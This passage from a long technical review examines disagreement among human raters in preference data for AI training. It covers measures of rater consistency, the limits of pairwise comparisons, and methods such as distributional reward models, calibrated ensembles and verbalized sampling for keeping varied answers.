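Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This figure comes from simulated panels of five raters and doesn't rely on repeated judgements.

The researchers instead grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance in random sets of the same rater's scores, and treated a higher ratio as a sign of inconsistency. But one theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who shows good judgement by scoring them differently also gets a higher ratio.

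Raters who were less consistent by this measure also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the simulated panels contained only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. These changes may reflect a disagreement between strict and lenient raters. If so, removing the lenient raters would exclude one side of that disagreement without making the data more accurate.

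Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different people. Repeating some questions is a more direct check and costs little. In their example, 500 repeated judgements at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

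Having the same raters repeat their ratings won't show whether they interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same ratings every time. Researchers should clarify the instructions before treating such disagreement as a difference in values.

#### Errors that raters share

Repeating questions can also fail to reveal lasting errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to distressing material or other strain may change which answers raters prefer. Suppose raters choose the more comforting of two answers 60% of the time when rested and 75% when under strain. If half of all judgements come from raters under strain, the comforting answer will be chosen 67.5% of the time overall. As with shared errors in crowds, averaging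 more judgements wouldn't remove the shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose how to look for the effect but present no new data. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and less comes from work comparing ordinary answers.

### Whether differences follow values and predict choices

Disagreement between raters can reflect their own values as well as noise. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which values social media posts expressed. Their ratings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. But for 8 of the 19 values in the study, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

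Disagreement among raters need not follow demographic groups. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) grouped raters using written descriptions of their values and concluded that, in one dataset, the most important differences did not match the available demographic categories. A developer who compares only men with women or the young with the old could mistake such disagreement for noise.

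#### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) tested whether people's differences carry over to new choices. It used the PRISM dataset, whose participants had said how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they rated any answers. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

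People's stated priorities had little connection to the measurable features of the answers they rated highly. For example, the researchers used cautious phrases as a measure of safety. On average, such measures predicted the ratings of people who valued the matching quality no better than they predicted other people's. But participants favoured models that others perceived as strong on the qualities the participants valued. Poor measures may therefore explain part of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they chose.

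Answer length, which the survey didn't mention, had the strongest association with ratings. Most people rated longer answers more highly, but the strength of this preference varied, with a mean of 0.23 on the study's scale and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these preferences follow a normal distribution, about one participant in eleven would favour shorter answers, other things being equal. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave less weight to length later, as we would expect if their preferences were lasting.

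Differences between participants' preferences were hard to measure for any one person. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02. Participants had a median of six conversations, and simulations showed that such low correlations would occur even if the differences were real.

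Accounting for differences between participants also did little to improve predictions. A model that used the same preferences for everyone correctly predicted which of two answers a participant rated higher 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. Demographic information made predictions worse. People's tastes differ, but those differences explained only a small part of their choices in short conversations with 2023 models.

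#### Discussion and better information

Discussion can correct mistakes, but people who agree afterwards may only have given in to the majority. So although groups that used the Habermas Machine converged, this doesn't show that their original disagreements were errors. A better test would be to give people new facts without revealing what others think.

Experience is another form of information. Among PRISM's returning participants, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions from two years earlier of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Broad wishes seem much more stable than judgements of single answers. However, agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than writing the same statement again.

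### Models that agree where people are divided

People are also split over everyday social dilemmas, where models usually take one side. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions. In one, the choice is between helping a friend study and getting enough sleep before an exam. For each request, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times.

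When people were split about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's answers recommended the same action. When one answer was taken from each of ten models from different families, an average of at least 83% agreed. If the ten models had chosen at random, the larger side would have averaged 62%. Switching to another assistant would therefore rarely give a user different advice.

With only ten people per case, some of these even splits are accidental. If 70% of a population favours one action, a random sample of ten splits five to five about 10% of the time. Each person also judged a case only once, so the split may include noise. Neither problem explains why the models agreed so strongly with one another.

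In cases where people largely agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite action 15% to 20% of the time, so the models' near-unanimity also doesn't mean that they reliably follow majority opinion.

Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, so their results don't show how often the models would have presented both sides without that instruction. The researchers also don't argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match the population. Users value consistency, but an assistant that always takes the same side pushes millions of people in the same direction.

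### When variety is wanted

A model can respond to real disagreement in several ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adapts its answer to a particular user, value or perspective.
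- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. A steerable model would put access for people with limited mobility first if told to. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents favour the three options respectively, a distributionally pluralistic model would give them in those proportions.

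#### Presenting the range

Presenting the range of reasonable answers suits requests for advice because it lets the user choose among them instead of leaving the choice to chance. Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues define these as answers that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the support of a significant part of the population. Too wide a range creates false balance by presenting a fringe claim as an equal alternative. Stating how much support each answer has would help, but the researchers note that models struggled to do this.

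Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety after training comes from removing poor answers and combining several views in one longer answer. Two such answers would resemble each other even though each contains several opinions, so measures that compare whole answers would overstate the loss. This explanation works better for advice than for fiction, because one answer can explain three views on car-free streets but can't combine the plots of ten different stories.

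#### Adapting to the user

Steerable pluralism is useful when users have said what they want, such as short answers. They then don't have to read about options they have already rejected. But a model may guess a user's views from a label such as nationality or age and produce a stereotype. Chen and colleagues found that demographics made predictions worse, which is a reason to rely on what users ask for.

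#### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating people, such as when a researcher tests survey questions before putting them to the public. For a single user who needs advice, it makes the answer depend partly on chance. It also reproduces harmful opinions if they are common, and someone has to choose which population the model should match.

A model can match a population's overall answers and still be far wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that reverses the two groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

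#### Questions that call for none of these

Some questions have one correct answer, and a model should give it. When Jiang and colleagues filtered real chatbot queries for Infinity-Chat, GPT-4o classified 8,817 of the queries they kept, about a quarter, as having a single valid answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Verification is the safer standard because a majority can be wrong.

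Contested questions usually contain factual ones. Whether a city should have more car-free streets depends on values and priorities, but how traffic changed after the last expansion is a factual question. A model can present several views on the policy and still give one figure for the change in traffic.

Variety is also unhelpful when people broadly agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model should then concentrate on the shared answer, and that varied answers aren't evidence that people really disagree. Nor is it useful for a model to reproduce variation that comes only from careless rating, such as the full range of scores for a reply to "Hello".

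Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that safety rules may exclude answers that many people would accept. For example, a model that handles emergency calls should give the same correct instructions every time, even if callers would prefer different ones.

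## Can preference data and training keep disagreement?

A model can learn about real disagreement only if the preference data records it. The most common kind of data, single choices between two answers by unnamed raters, often does not. Some remedies collect richer data or change how training uses it, while others only make a model's answers more varied. Varied answers can still misrepresent who disagrees and how much. For example, if nine people in ten want a cat, a model misrepresents that population when it recommends cats, fish, hamsters and budgies equally often.

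### What pairs of answers cannot show

Suppose half of a population prefers cats to fish and fish to hamsters, and the other half ranks the three in reverse. The population splits 50/50 on every pair, as would a population that chooses at random. If each anonymous rater supplies only one comparison, both populations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

The difference matters to the model's users. A model that always recommends fish gives nobody in the divided population their first choice, while in the random population no recommendation is better than another.

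Asking each rater to pick a favourite from all three pets separates the two populations, because fish never comes first in the divided one.

| Population | Cat first | Fish first | Hamster first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, always follows its ranking | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Divided, sometimes departs from its ranking | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middle row extends the Bradley–Terry model to three answers. The chance of choosing an answer is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three. In this example, half the population scores the cat 2, the fish 0 and the hamster −2, and the other half reverses these scores. Both halves pick the fish with probability 1/(e² + 1 + e⁻²), or about 12%. We still learn nothing from the pairs, because one half prefers the cat to the fish 88% of the time and the other half 12%, which averages 50%.

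Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the problem is general. They assume that each rater scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or warmth, and that the weights differ between raters. If half of the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite, raters split evenly on every pair of answers, so single comparisons can't reveal the weights, no matter how many are collected.

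Three-way choices solve this problem in principle. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and others, which shows that the whole distribution of weights can be identified from each rater choosing once among three answers. The theorem assumes unlimited raters, a distribution without extremely heavy tails, answers that vary in every feature, and raters whose tastes are unrelated to the answers they see.

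Real preference data can easily violate the last two conditions. If raters choose among three secular replies to a grieving user, their choices don't measure the demand for religious ones. A third candidate therefore helps only if the candidates vary, which negatively correlated sampling tries to ensure. In PRISM, participants' own ratings influenced which answers they saw next.

Some developers already have suitable data, because rankings like the ones InstructGPT's raters made contain several three-way choices. Splitting the rankings into separate, anonymous pairs discards that information.

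#### A test with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater chose once, from two or three phrases such as "act wild and crazy". They then trained a model for each type of rater. They repeatedly estimated how likely each rater was to belong to each type, then retrained each type's model with more weight on the choices of raters likely to belong to it.

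The table shows how accurately the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices. The last row comes from a large dataset in which the researchers knew each rater's personality.

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

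A third option helped with the opposed personalities, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached with known personalities. A theorem about unlimited raters doesn't guarantee good estimates from a limited number. A developer who identifies the distribution also learns only how many people have each taste, not who they are, because one choice is weak evidence about the person who made it.

Developers need many choices from a person to learn that person's tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that sufficiently varied pairs of answers would identify the weight one rater gives each feature if the rater's probability of choosing each answer were known. The number of different pairs must grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features.

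### What repeated judgements and ties add

Raters may also have no preference between two answers, which a forced choice conceals. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a split between anonymous raters leaves open. For one pair of answers, they define three quantities:

- μ is the chance that a rater picks A minus the chance that they pick B, so a 60/40 split gives μ = 0.2.
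- τ is the variance of that difference between raters, and measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of judgements in which the rater has no preference.

Single forced choices reveal μ. About the other two they imply only that

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a 60/40 split, α can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, 20% of raters prefer A, nobody prefers B and the other 80% choose at random, so A gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the choices. If every judgement expresses a preference, τ can still be anything from 0 (all noise) to 0.96 (all lasting disagreement).

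Repeated judgements by the same rater identify τ because lasting disagreement makes raters agree with themselves more often than with each other, as the previous section showed.

Asking a rater to compare the same two answers repeatedly can't show whether the rater wavers between them or finds them equally good, since either kind of rater chooses inconsistently. Letting raters abstain or declare a tie reveals α, but doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated comparisons and data on abstentions or ties to find all three quantities.

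They tested this on simulated data where the right response to a disagreement was to treat it as noise, adapt answers to each user, or ask for more information. Ordinary preference pairs identified the right response little better than guessing. Adding repeated judgements identified the cases that needed adapted answers, and adding abstentions identified those that needed more information. Only adding both reliably identified all three kinds of case.

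It is hard to judge from these results how many repeated judgements developers would need. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs of judgements per question, alongside 512 ordinary comparisons. But the theorem's worst-case guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs for one question with the simulation's margins and 95% confidence. Developers could collect repeated judgements for a small sample of questions, but that would not show which other questions divide people.

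The analysis also assumes that raters without a preference choose A or B with equal probability. If they pick the more familiar answer instead, they can create an apparent majority for it. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the familiar answer, 30% prefer the unusual one, and 40% have no preference but always pick the familiar one. The data would show a 70/30 majority even though the raters with a preference were evenly split. An option to declare a tie would reveal this if raters used it.

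#### How strongly people feel

As the work on distortion showed, comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to people. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the best single model for a mixed population maximises the average reward across types of user, but developers can't work out that average from anonymous comparisons. The paper's results suggest that even a little information about raters improves training, and that full feedback from every type of user allows a model to approach the best one. A developer who discards raters' identities to simplify a dataset therefore loses information that could improve a single shared model, as well as the ability to personalise.

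### Reward models that keep a spread

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for merged judgements, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts an average score m and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores, which allows for shapes such as two separate peaks.

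A wider spread in an answer's scores brings its win rates closer to 50%. Suppose an answer with an average score of 0 is compared with a weaker answer that everyone scores −1 and a stronger one that everyone scores 1. If its σ is 1, it beats the weaker answer 84% of the time and loses to the stronger one just as often. If its σ is 3, both figures fall to 63%, so the more divisive answer loses more often to the weaker answer but also beats the stronger one more often.

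Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss changed the value of some options but not others. The model correctly predicted a wide spread for the affected options. They then used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements and calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. For the version with averages and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for harmlessness judgements alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data revealed that it mixed two standards, even though the model had no labels showing which standard applied to each judgement.

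The researchers also made the reward model more cautious by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution rather than at its average. On the jailbreak prompts described earlier, the version with a fixed list of scores then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

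This caution is appropriate for safety, but it makes disagreement about taste harder to preserve. If a religious reply comforts some grieving users and annoys others, its scores vary widely and its score at the bottom 1% is low, so training would steer the model away from it. A developer can therefore use the method's measure of disagreement to avoid every answer that divides people.

The spread also doesn't show who disagrees. The method draws the scores of the two answers independently, so it can't represent that the people who love cats are the ones who put hamsters last. It also can't detect the division among the pet owners at the start of this section. When raters split 50/50 on every pair, equal average scores fit perfectly with any standard deviations, because Φ(0) is always one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count inconsistent judgement as a possible source of spread, so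 a wide spread may reflect noise rather than disagreement.

#### Calibrated ensembles

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several reward models, each with a consistent set of preferences, and weight them to match the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. They call the models pairwise calibrated when these two shares match for every pair of answers, and they measure the error as the average squared difference between the shares.

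Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one in steps:

1. Several raters judge each pair, and the researchers record the share who prefer each answer instead of only the majority's choice.
2. They train a first reward model to match these shares.
3. They subtract the ensemble's predicted shares from the recorded ones and train another reward model on the remaining errors.
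4. They recalculate the weights of all the reward models so far, then return to step 3 until the error stops falling or the ensemble reaches a set size.

Developers can then train a separate language model on each reward model. They could show users an answer from each language model, let users choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, one of which used scores from models rather than people. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had lower error than any single reward model could achieve by casting one fixed vote per pair. The improvement levelled off at around six models. The reward models also ranked new answers differently, so they had learned different preferences.

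A single fixed vote is a weak baseline. When raters split 60/40 on a pair of answers, its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict the 60% exactly. An ensemble's advantage comes in the next stage of training. Optimising one model against a Bradley–Terry score can turn 60/40 into 98/2, while separate models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 keep the minority's answer available. Preference matching is meant to do the same with a single model.

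Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can misrepresent the population. An ensemble for the divided pet owners could contain two equally weighted reward models, one that ranks cat over hamster over fish and another that ranks fish over hamster over cat. They split 50/50 on every pair, as the owners do. But half of the resulting models would recommend fish, which is nobody's first choice, and none would recommend a hamster, which is the first choice of half the owners. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous pairwise comparisons can't identify the true mixture of preferences, and that matching people's first choices from larger sets would require richer data such as rankings.

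#### Small errors and small minorities

An ensemble can also have a low calibration error while ignoring a minority of raters. Suppose 90% of raters always agree with each other and the other 10% always prefer the opposite answer. An ensemble that leaves out the minority predicts that 100% of raters will prefer the majority's answer. The true figure is 90%, so the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. For a 5% minority, the error would be 0.0025.

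Halpern and colleagues also propose removing reward models that disagree too often with the population, because some may represent extreme views. They prove that this need not raise the calibration error much. In the example, the minority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time, and the majority's does so 10% of the time. A strict enough limit on disagreement would remove the minority's model whether the minority wanted something dangerous or just preferred blunt answers.

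The recorded shares are also noisy. The two largest human-rated datasets had four or fewer judgements per pair on average. If each of four raters has a 60% chance of preferring A, their recorded share will typically differ from 60% by about 24 percentage points (one standard deviation). Collecting more pairs reduces the effect of this noise on training.

### Keeping every rating

Developers could make a simpler change and stop combining several ratings into one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026) with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. Raters gave differing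 scores to about 85% of the answers.

Ali and colleagues made five versions of the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
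| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging the ratings worked almost as well, and an average doesn't show whether raters disagreed. An answer that all raters score 3 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5. The benefit may have come from information about degree, which averaging and keeping every rating both retain and a majority vote loses. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a two-point version did (0.242 versus 0.198), which supports this interpretation.

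Models trained only on unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply because they had much less data to learn from. Removing every answer on which raters differed left only about 15% of the answers.

The experiment shows that discarding dissent can make a model worse on a quality developers want to improve, but not that the trained models kept the dissent. Ali and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time, so they could not observe whether the models reproduced a split among raters.

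The choice of raters affected the models' behaviour. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. But members of the same group agreed only modestly with each other, with reliability scores of 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Training a separate model for each group would therefore still combine ratings from people who often disagree.

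### Training models to vary their answers

Other methods reward variety directly. Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes which answers DPO learns from. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then labels the most unusual high-scoring answer "chosen" and the most conventional low-scoring answer "rejected".

A model might write ten good answers, nine recommending a cat and one a budgie. If the budgie answer is labelled "chosen" because it is rare, training pushes the model towards it. This can increase variety without rewarding bad answers, but the resulting records no longer describe what people prefer.

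The same year, Li and colleagues proposed Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The method uses a classifier to identify answers that mean much the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the model's other answers to the prompt. Suppose seven of eight answers recommend a cat and score 0.8 for quality, while the eighth recommends fish and scores 0.7. If the measure is the share of the other answers that differ, it is 1/7 for each cat answer and 1 for the fish answer, so their rewards are about 0.11 and 0.7.

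As fish becomes more common, its advantage shrinks. If all four pets in the earlier example were equally good, this reward alone would push the model to recommend each a quarter of the time, whether 40% of people wanted a cat or 90% did. The reward measures repetition, not how many people want each answer.

#### Keeping the range of topics from pretraining

Another approach tries to prevent the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which the Olmo 3 models lost the most. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, first measured the loss in two families of open models by asking for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. The variety of the stories increased with model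 size among base models but generally decreased with size among models with further training. In the researchers' own training runs, variety fell as the models fitted the fine-tuning examples more closely and as the number of examples grew.

Their method separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let x be the prompt, y the answer and z a short description of the answer's content. The probability of an answer is then

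P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all descriptions, R is the probability of each description and Q is the probability of the answer given the description. Fine-tuning should improve Q without narrowing R.

Springer and colleagues place labels such as topic, domain and named characters before each document during pretraining, so the model learns to write labels first. The fine-tuning examples also contain labels, but the training loss covers only the answer. The finished model writes its own labels, then an answer that fits them. The researchers call these labels annotations, but they describe documents, not raters' judgements.

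On the story task, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. Models trained this way also gave more varied answers on three other sets of prompts, and the researchers report a better trade-off between variety and quality than with ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that developers must label documents before pretraining, so they can't apply the full method to an existing model.

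This method preserves the range found in the pretraining documents. If a third of the relevant documents discuss cats, that reflects what people have published, which may differ greatly from what today's users want. The method makes stories less alike, but it can't show how many readers prefer each kind.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users can recover some variety without further training by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, a method called verbalized sampling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that a model trained to give the most typical response will give a different typical response to each kind of request. A request for a joke should produce one particular joke, a request for a list of jokes should produce several different ones, and a request for jokes with probabilities should produce something closer to the range that the model learned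 in pretraining.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Human evaluation scores rose by up to 25.7%, but the raters were judging how much the texts differed, not how good they were. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once, so they usually requested about five. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones below a certain probability.

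More capable models gained more from the method, which suggests it could become more useful as models improve. Springer and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked models to write several different stories in one conversation, without probabilities. This increased variety but didn't close the gap with the base models.

The probabilities that a model writes beside its answers don't show what share of people would give each answer. In one example, a model asked to name a US state gave California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. Finding out whether 17% of people would say Alaska would require asking them.

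Verbalized sampling did make models behave more like humans in one test, where they simulated people being persuaded to donate to charity. With it, some models did as well as one fine-tuned for the task. A comparison with real people, like the one in this test, is needed to show that added variety is also accurate.

#### Steering away from the usual answer

Other tools let users see and avoid a model's typical answers. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes one that samples 12 answers to a prompt, maps how similar they are and identifies the phrases they share. A slider controls how strongly the model avoids typical answers. Diversity rose by between 85% and 167%, but beyond a certain setting the answers became less relevant without becoming more original.

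Sixteen people who regularly used AI for creative work tried the tool. Eleven were willing to use its strongest setting for several tasks, compared with three for the ordinary output, and they also rated the tool's answers as more useful and coherent. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some users like less typical text when offered it. The tool steers away from the model's average rather than towards the views of any group, so its output doesn't show what a particular group thinks.

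### Rewarding people for originality

People's writing with AI also depends on what they gain by being different. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write short stories and another 400 to write sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini freely. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for originality relative to other participants and offered others a bonus for technical quality.

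Among people who used AI for the sales pitches, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches by six of seven measures based on embeddings. For the stories, most measures also showed more variety, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. People competed for the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the effect.

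The gain came mainly from people's editing. Participants rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. In the sales pitches, the median share of AI text was 67% for participants rewarded for originality and 87% for those rewarded for quality. The AI's first full drafts were much more alike than the texts people submitted. AI-assisted writing was still less varied than unassisted writing by most measures. Participants rewarded for originality also scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

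A similar bonus could help developers collect more varied example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but it would be a poor way to find out what people want. If the bonus depends on standing out, someone who would otherwise recommend a cat has a reason to recommend an iguana, and a developer who counted the answers would overestimate how many people favor iguanas.
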